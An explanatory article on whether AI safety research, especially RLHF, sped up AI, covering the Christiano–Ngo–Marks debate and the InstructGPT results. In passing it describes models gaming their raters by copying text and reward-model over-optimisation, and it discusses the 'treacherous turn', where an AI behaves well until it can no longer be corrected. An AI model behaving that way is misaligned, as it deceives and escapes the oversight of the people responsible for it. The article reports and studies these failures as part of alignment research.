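# Did AI safety research speed up AI? RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability

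## What the dispute is about

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Alignment research, the branch most relevant here, tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems better at tasks in general. The same people at a few companies, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have often done both, sometimes in a single paper. For some years, people in the field have argued over whether safety research sped up the technology it was meant to make safe.

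The dispute covers several bodies of work. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Another is scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The dispute also covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, and, more recently, the effort to have AI systems do alignment research. Few of the people involved deny that some of this work helped the industry. They disagree about how much it helped, whether the same thing would have happened anyway, and whether that was bad.

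### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by repeatedly choosing one, adding it to the text, and running the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have had further training.

Pre-training is the first stage, and for most of the years in dispute it was by far the most expensive. The network processes a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly more accurate. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about the world, but all it does is continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

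Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF is another form of fine-tuning that uses people's comparisons of answers instead of written examples. Fine-tuning turns a model that continues text into an assistant, so much of the dispute is about who developed it and why.

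### Dates and people

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI from human preferences, a method that developed into the RLHF used on language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019. It published its scaling laws paper in January 2020 and introduced GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, that May. In early 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF to follow instructions, and at the end of November it released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF in January 2023. Richard Ngo published a long critique of the field, including Christiano, in August 2026.

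Christiano is the central figure in the dispute. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment on 9 September. He now sits on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. He holds that RLHF was a sensible first step towards harder alignment problems and that it sped up AI only a little.

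Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument has taken place, argued in 2023 that RLHF had made ChatGPT's success possible. Richard Ngo's critique, *What just happened?* (2026), is partly a confession, since he worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. Sam Marks, who replied to it, leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Dario Amodei, who led the work on scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, is mostly someone the others argue about.

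### What a capability externality is

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in the pace of AI development, that is a side effect of safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which did much to establish the term, explains it with three models. Model A has a score on some measure of safety, such as how reliably it flags unusual inputs. Model B scores higher on that measure but is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C scores higher on safety and is also better at tasks in general. The extra ability in C is the externality. If a paper reports only the safety score, readers can't tell whether its model is like B or C.

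Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training models on human preferences can easily make them more capable as well as safer, because "users prefer smarter models". Work on truthfulness can do the same, since truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a capability, with calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. They advise anyone who wants a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

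Their example covers only the abilities of a particular model. The wider dispute is also about how fast AI advances, and a safety paper can affect that without improving any existing model if it leads someone to fund the next one.

### How safety work speeds AI up

The simplest way safety research could speed up AI is for other people to reuse its techniques. Ngo traces RLHF through OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers concerned with alignment applied it to language models and the results fed into commercial chatbots. Reuse at least leaves papers and code that outsiders can use as evidence when they argue about it.

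Knowledge can guide investment even if nobody copies any code. A formula that predicts how much better a larger model will be is very useful before spending millions of dollars on one. Ngo thinks the scaling laws paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He is unsure what to conclude from that, because he generally favours scientists telling people what they find.

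Alignment also has commercial value, because an assistant that does what the customer asked is worth much more than one that ignores the request or insults the customer. Marks concedes almost all of this. In reply to Ngo, he wrote that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so he regards it as basically inevitable that progress on alignment will speed up commercialisation, and with it capabilities. He adds that developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are. Another commenter argued that a company cannot deploy a model it cannot align, and that an undeployed model earns no money to fund the next one.

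Money and competitors can arrive in quantities out of all proportion to the technical advance that attracted them. Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. That money went to rivals as well as to OpenAI. Someone could therefore think RLHF a modest improvement to the model and still think it had a large effect, if the modest improvement was what made the public pay attention. (Whether it was is a separate fight, and a long one.)

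The last route is through the researchers themselves. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and then moved to DeepMind, where most senior researchers doubted that language alone would lead very far. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, credits Irving's arrival with tipping the balance toward language models. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Ngo also recalls that the case for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, included the idea that a model able to look things up would be more honest. That idea drew several alignment-minded researchers to the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

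### Is faster progress a cost?

Many people outside the field would see nothing wrong with anything on that list. The complaint depends on a further belief that the time to solve alignment is limited. Nobody yet knows how to align a system far more capable than its makers. If working that out takes years, anything that brings such a system closer leaves less time to do it.

A commenter under Ngo's essay made a sharper version of this argument. Companies will work on obvious, embarrassing problems whenever they turn up, because customers and politicians will make them. Reaching that stage sooner gains nothing, since the period after it is about as long either way. It only shortens the period before, when people could have been working on problems too obscure for any company to fund.

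The stakes in this argument have risen, even for people who were once fairly relaxed about it. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) describes a near-term risk that AI systems start automating AI research, capabilities increase rapidly, and people permanently lose control. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and says the figures convey his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Someone with estimates this high has reason to argue about even a few months of acceleration.

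Others see little or no harm in speeding up AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about externalities, but they say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, since they can help or harm safety, and that humanity will eventually need them to reach its full potential. One of Ngo's commenters pointed out that many people who fear AGI also want cancer cured and poverty ended, and will accept some risk to get there sooner. Another commenter doubted that the extra time would do much good. In that commenter's view, if every safety-minded researcher had walked away fifteen years ago, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly, and the people worried about extinction would now be outsiders with no influence over the companies. According to the overhang argument, holding back now only leads to a more abrupt jump later.

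Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad, because he does not trust himself to reason about consequences on that scale. Whether he is right about the people is a separate question from whether the acceleration did harm, and the debate is heated partly because the two are treated as one.

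### Three ways of keeping account

Even if we assume that faster AI progress is harmful, we still need to specify how to measure it, and there are at least three ways.

Gross contribution is the amount of progress that relied on a piece of work. One can estimate it by imagining history without the work, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much later some milestone would arrive. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had done the work, allowing for how people would have responded. Others might have done the same thing a year later (usually called replaceability), and the original researchers would have worked on something else. Safety at a given level of capability is how safe a system is compared with an equally capable one, regardless of when each was built.

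That third measure underlies differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities so that systems are safer at each level of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea, want researchers to show that they have improved the balance between safety and capability. They suggest that more cautious researchers look for safety gains that bring almost no gain in capability.

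These measures can point in opposite directions. In a made-up case, a safety team of ten people invents a new training method that every lab adopts. The first AI able to do a researcher's whole job arrives in month 60, when it passes 70 out of 100 safety tests.

Without the method, and with everything else unchanged, that AI would arrive in month 72 instead of month 60. The method's gross contribution is therefore twelve months of acceleration, which is bad for anyone who wanted more time.

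Now suppose the team never forms. A rival company develops a similar method later, which delays the industry by three months. But the ten people take capabilities jobs instead, and their work speeds the industry up by five months. The AI arrives in month 60 + 3 − 5 = 58, so on the counterfactual account the team delayed it by two months.

The number of safety tests passed is a third measure. Suppose the rival's method was clumsier and left more visible faults, and other researchers spent those years fixing them, so that the AI of month 58 passes 80 tests. The world with the safety team then has the less safe system at the same level of capability, so the team did harm by this measure. If the faults instead proved too hard to fix and the AI of month 58 passes only 50 tests, the team did good by this measure, even though the other two figures are unchanged.

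In real disputes, people also compare the actual world with different alternatives. In the replies to Ngo's essay, one commenter argued that accusing the safety community of making alignment worse means saying that things would be better had the community never existed. By that standard, the commenter thought, the community has done well, because without it systems as capable as today's would be less safe. Using any other standard, on this view, is like accusing a charitable movement of harming animals because some of its members chose to work on other causes. An opposing commenter thought the fair comparison was with an obvious alternative in which the same people had refused to do capabilities work and stuck to safety, which would have left alignment further along at today's level of capability. Both commenters used the same measure, and each chose a reasonable alternative to compare with.

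Marks accepted many of the examples of acceleration but thought Ngo had treated the benefits of alignment work as close to nil. He pointed out that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly do not, and that they write out their reasoning in text that people can monitor, which was not inevitable. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected, but he thought most of it was luck and did not believe anyone could evaluate the counterfactuals reliably enough to settle the point.

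## Training AI from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

Arguments about whether safety research sped up AI usually begin with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of the disagreement depends on what the method does to a model. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to earn more reward. In a video game the reward can be the score. Nobody can write a formula that scores a helpful answer or a good summary, so RLHF gets the reward from a second network, called a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Four papers published between 2017 and 2022 extended the method from video games to the language model InstructGPT. Christiano was an author of all four, and Amodei of the first three.

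### How RLHF works

The steps below follow the description of InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They start from a pre-trained language model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

First, a labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt and several of the model's answers, and picks the best one. Researchers ask for comparisons instead of scores out of ten because people compare answers more consistently than they score them.

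Next, the researchers fit the reward model to those choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a single number, *r(x, y)*. The further one answer's score is above another's, the higher the predicted chance that a person would prefer it. If the labeller chose answer *y_w* over answer *y_l*, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

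where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose a customer asks for a very short story about a frog. The labeller prefers answer A to answer B, but early in training the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores swap, the predicted chance rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37.

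Last comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, in small steps. The score has a penalty subtracted from it, so the full reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

and the objective is to make the average of *R* over all prompts and answers as high as possible. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The constant β sets how much it costs to drift away from the starting model.

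Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the frog story A is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and training has made each token 1.5 times as likely as before, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × log 1.5, or about 40.5. The penalty is then 0.02 × 40.5 = 0.81, which lowers A's reward from 1.2 to 0.39. If B's probability has not changed, B has no penalty and its reward is still 0.40. At about that point, shifting probability from B to A no longer raises the average reward.

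The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people judged. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues left it out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a model rewarded for cheerful prose wrote strings of disconnected words, with "easily" three times in a row.

PPO is also complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without having it write new answers during training. The method matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and answering single questions.

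### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues aimed to show that human feedback could train modern neural networks without an impractical amount of human labour. Other researchers had trained programs from ratings and rankings for years, but on much simpler tasks.

The team hid the true reward from the programs in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took three to five seconds on average. The team used reinforcement learning algorithms older than PPO, with no penalty for drifting from a starting model, since the programs started from scratch.

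With 700 comparisons, the programs did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as programs trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the programs had learned substantially in most of the games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than one standard algorithm trained on the real score. A program exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points, but the labellers gave it credit for getting closer.

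The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. The robot learned to land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. Labour was no longer the obstacle, since the feedback for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing.

They also found an early example of the problems an outdated reward model can cause. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

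### Cheerful stories and Reddit summaries

Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, brought the method to language models. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage of fiction and picked the most positive and happy one. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Using 20,000 choices made little difference.

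Summarising went less well. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, and they liked the source's first three sentences, copied out by a program, even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were looking for copied text as a quick check on accuracy, and that the model had learned to pass that check. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers examined 30 summaries of Reddit posts, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had only imitated human-written summaries.

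The method can also train a model towards a bad goal, as one accident showed. A programming error reversed the signs of the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to write natural English that labellers would like as little as possible. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and while the researchers were asleep, the model began to write only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings.

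In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much more effort into the labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches so they had time to check the quality. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

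This time the models wrote good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, which had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time.

Some of that gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length took about five percentage points off their scores, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation in the 6.7-billion-parameter models. When the researchers optimized increasingly hard against the reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model was giving its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least.

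Labellers had spent thousands of hours on the project, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long again writing example summaries for the model to imitate. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well imitation would have done with equally good data. This matters later because Christiano's defence relies partly on the claim that imitation would have been nearly as good.

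### InstructGPT

OpenAI's customers wanted help with hundreds of tasks besides summarising. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts for the comparisons came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

The supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by labellers. The team trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 other prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. The team trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter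 reward model.

All this cost much less than building GPT-3. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the computing used for pre-training. The labellers' work cost extra, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total at a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

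Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

The results on harm were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, about as many when the prompt gave no such instruction, and many more when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Labellers were told to put helpfulness first during training, and the model would give tips on stealing from a grocery store if a user asked for them.

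RLHF also lowered scores on several standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pre-training text. "InstructGPT" normally means the version with this correction. The table gives scores out of 100 on prompts without worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | RLHF without the correction, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
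|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT model's scores came closer to GPT-3's. It matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and scored about two points lower on DROP and three points lower on translation.

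Ouyang and colleagues argued that a low alignment tax matters for safety, because developers have an incentive to leave a model unaligned if aligning it makes it perform worse.

### A small model against a large one

In the most frequently quoted result, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. They also thought that aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of task their customers set.

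Ngo uses this result as evidence that RLHF mattered a great deal. Quoting it in *What just happened?*, he adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, and he refers readers to the paper's opening chart. He misreads the paper, because the larger model in the quoted result is plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models differ only in size and in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. The chart includes a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters only as a baseline, and shows how often labellers preferred each of the other models to it. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the small model beating the large fine-tuned one in either their abstract or their list of main findings.

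The comparison was between a small model trained with both example answers and RLHF and a model a hundred times larger trained with neither. It therefore cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the examples, or show that RLHF beat the imitation of good examples, as Ngo's reading implies. Ouyang and colleagues did find that adding RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, but the RLHF models had learned from the human rankings as well, so this comparison also involved unequal amounts of human data.

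Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher whom Ouyang and colleagues thank in their acknowledgements, is credited with the objection that the judging inflated the result. InstructGPT was trained to please a certain kind of labeller, and the same kind of labeller then compared it with GPT-3, which had no such training. Some of InstructGPT's advantage could therefore come from matching the labellers' tastes and habits. Ziegler and colleagues had already described this kind of evaluation as "perilous", a concern supported by how much their own labellers liked copied sentences.

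Ouyang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these people preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model probably had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group came from the same suppliers, so they were still the same kind of labeller in Barnes's sense. The team also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, in case the usual ones favoured InstructGPT, and the results hardly changed. In the final evaluations, labellers used a slightly different standard from the one used in training, putting truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

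There is also a little evidence from outside OpenAI. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found that human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3's. So people probably found InstructGPT more useful, and by a wide margin. It is much less certain that the improvement was equivalent to making the model a hundred times larger, because that figure depends on whose preferences are measured.

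### Usefulness and underlying ability

By ordinary measures of capability, the small InstructGPT model was worse than the large GPT-3. It scored 55 on HellaSwag, compared with 78 for GPT-3, and 26 on translation, compared with 39. It also mostly scored a little below the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 it was fine-tuned from. It was the only InstructGPT model that did worse than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though the difference was slight.

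InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to do what the user asked. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote several more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt asked what a list in a piece of computer code was for. GPT-3 could answer correctly about half the time, but the sample that Ouyang and colleagues printed was a set of multiple-choice options with no answer. GPT-3 already had much of the necessary ability, and a skilled user could bring out some of it with a better prompt.

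This doesn't quite prove that RLHF left ability unchanged, because the standard tests cover little of what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Nobody had a test that could show whether RLHF had improved the model's ability to write or made its existing ability easier to draw out.

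The answer depends partly on what counts as a capability. People who count whatever an ordinary user can get out of a model will think that RLHF produced a very large gain for less than 2% of the computing, while those who count what an expert could get out of it with the best possible prompt will see a small gain or even a loss. Both groups can cite the same paper, and they often do not say which definition they are using.

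Ziegler and colleagues point out that, with the penalty, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. RLHF can therefore only change how likely the model is to give answers that it could already have given. This might seem to favour the expert's definition, but the changes can be enormous. In the frog example, a score difference of 0.8 and a β of 0.02 allow the probability of answer A relative to B to grow by a factor of e^40, which is more than a hundred million billion. An answer that the starting model would never have given in practice could become its usual one.

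Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach new skills. In the 2017 experiments, it taught a simulated robot to do backflips, though the robot had started out unable to do anything. InstructGPT's test scores suggest that the method changed that model less dramatically.

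## The case that RLHF research was worth doing

Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 because the methods he had more hope for would need it as a starting point. He did not expect RLHF itself to solve alignment, and he thought simple versions of it would run into serious trouble and might fail completely. He explained his reasons for doing the work about two months after ChatGPT's release, when others in the safety community were arguing that the research had done more harm than good.

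Christiano's basic view dates from 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rate highest. He saw two difficulties with this. The first is that consequences are hard to judge, especially for complicated actions. The second is that a capable system might behave well while people could still correct it, then turn on them once they could not (a "treacherous turn"). Low ratings do little to prevent this, because it may be too late by the time there is bad behavior to rate. Christiano did not know whether these difficulties would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

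### What was meant to come next

By about 2018, researchers had three proposals for scalable oversight. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person starts again with the improved system and a harder question. Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Jan Leike, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next system.

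Suppose an AI system writes a 10,000-line program and the reviewer has an hour, which is too little time to read it all. In a debate, a second system could point to one line and argue that it sends customers' passwords to a stranger, and the reviewer could check that line in a few minutes. The hope is that a person can confirm a flaw that only a very capable system could have found.

All three proposals need a model that can learn from a modest amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, so they were not interested in the more fundamental ways it might fail. The experiments with Atari games and a backflipping robot showed that people could supply enough feedback at a reasonable cost. Christiano then hoped to have the method working on language models by mid-2018 and a first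 prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later wrote that both schedules were about two and a half times too optimistic.

### Christiano's reasons

Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on the harder problems of alignment until somebody has implemented the basic solution. A researcher who proposes a fix for a speculative flaw in RLHF will not persuade anyone if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw, and if existing models misbehave in plenty of more ordinary ways. People can make reasonable arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building the system and studying it, and Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. He also thought that a lot of older alignment research was necessary only if human feedback needed an impossible number of examples, so it was worth finding out whether it did.

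Two other alignment methods, debate and recursive reward modelling, build directly on RLHF, and Christiano considers both plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people. A commenter in another discussion of human feedback said it was better for AI companies to get used to using human judgement than to rely entirely on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems.

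Building alignment techniques also gives researchers engineering experience. Christiano illustrates this with his long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of these plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that researchers can get complicated things to work by taking small steps. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they would have very little engineering experience when they had something important to implement.

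Christiano's last argument is that RLHF does little for the abilities that make AI dangerous and affects the risk mainly by making AI more useful. He compares delaying AI by holding RLHF back to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might be a sensible way to keep taxes low, but it is a bad way to reduce the harm they do. The comparison works only if the delay is small, so it would not persuade someone who thought RLHF had sped up AI by a year. Christiano's own rough guess is a few days.

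Christiano also argues that RLHF did little for the companies' income, because imitating good examples works nearly as well and other crude fixes could have dealt with many of the same problems. If so, RLHF also deserves little credit for the good behaviour of the early assistants. Most of its benefit would have to come from later research that built on it, so the defence depends heavily on whether that research happened.

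Christiano wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that anyone doing it should be able to explain which important failure it addresses. The projects he wanted to see included training models to answer correctly when people can't check the answers, detecting when models leave out information they apparently have, and deliberately producing small examples of the treacherous turn.

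Christiano also volunteered the objection he found most convincing, that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that work with small models. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. Christiano had expected debate, and splitting questions into parts, to become interesting with models the size of curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

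### Whether the next step came

Ngo concludes in *What just happened?* that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and says neither got very far. Researchers at Anthropic replaced some human comparisons with comparisons made by an AI system, then had models write tests and look for faults in other models. Ngo thinks Anthropic now uses AI help so widely and haphazardly that it cannot reliably track whether its current models are deceiving it.

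He is nearly as critical of the theory. He agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem, because parts that are each safe can still interact in dangerous ways. Of the three proposals, he credits only debate with substantial theoretical results. He has yet to see a significant insight in those results, but he admits that he has not evaluated Irving's mathematical work on debate.

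This seems a fair description of what happened to the original plans, but a bit harsh on the practice that replaced them. Having AI systems help judge other AI systems is close to what recursive reward modelling proposed, and in 2023 Christiano was still hoping for better feedback from "combinations of human and AI work". So companies took up part of the idea. Ngo's complaint is that they did so without a principled way for people to verify the result, and verification was the plans' purpose.

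In his reply to Ngo's essay, Marks treats scalable oversight research as unfinished. He expects people to need AI help with tasks that cannot be scored automatically, such as investigating an incident and writing a broadly accurate report on it. Ngo predicts that most scalable oversight methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to oversee much more capable ones. Nobody can test that prediction properly until the more capable models exist.

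Marks also defends starting with RLHF. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, the benefit might have come entirely from the human labels that the judges supplied, not from the debating. Only a comparison with plain human feedback could show the difference. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he would rather people studied debate as Darwin studied beetles, with an interest in things others would consider mundane.

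Marks is right that researchers needed a baseline for comparison, but a baseline doesn't have to be a product, so that need doesn't justify everything OpenAI did. Christiano himself says his team polished its work on summaries until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it in production. The commenter who praised human feedback as a better habit for AI companies also thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining its plain form.

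### What alignment research learned

One fairly clear scientific gain was the finding by Stiennon and colleagues that too much training against the reward model makes summaries worse. Yudkowsky, who does not praise much alignment research, said in the discussion of *What just happened?* that he was happy they had realised the method would break under too much pressure and then measured how much it could take, which he called "unprecedented back then". Ngo said this should noticeably change his view, and that it moved him a bit towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. The finding was a small example of what Christiano had promised, because people learned something about how RLHF fails by building it.

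Other benefits are harder to credit to RLHF. Marks listed several ways in which current AI could be worse. Besides the restraint and readable reasoning mentioned earlier, he noted that today's models are of some use on tasks where no program can check the answer, including investigating AI behaviour and helping with alignment. He could imagine models that were brilliant at making money but useless for those tasks. But he attributes all of these advantages largely to building AI out of language models. They are evidence that language models are a safer kind of AI, and language models would probably have been developed without RLHF.

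### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics accept that RLHF improves behaviour but object that it hides the problems that remain. People can only penalise faults they notice, so training removes those and leaves behaviour that only looks fine. Something similar happened with the 2019 summariser, which pleased its labellers by copying whole sentences. Researchers might then have no visible faults to study, and companies might feel safer than they were.

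Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. For example, they could reward a model using ratings from people who spend three minutes on each answer, then have experts spend three hours on the same answers. If the experts find serious faults in answers that the raters liked, the model has learned to produce answers that only look right. Alignment researchers want to study systems that mislead their overseers in this way, and he thinks RLHF makes examples much easier to produce.

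He also doubts that withholding RLHF would force anyone to find a deeper solution. A company that runs into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF, and using RLHF gets easier every year. If the company couldn't use it, it would use a cruder fix. This argument is persuasive about companies with a product to sell. It is less persuasive about outsiders, who see only the finished assistant and may reasonably conclude from its behavior that its makers understand it.

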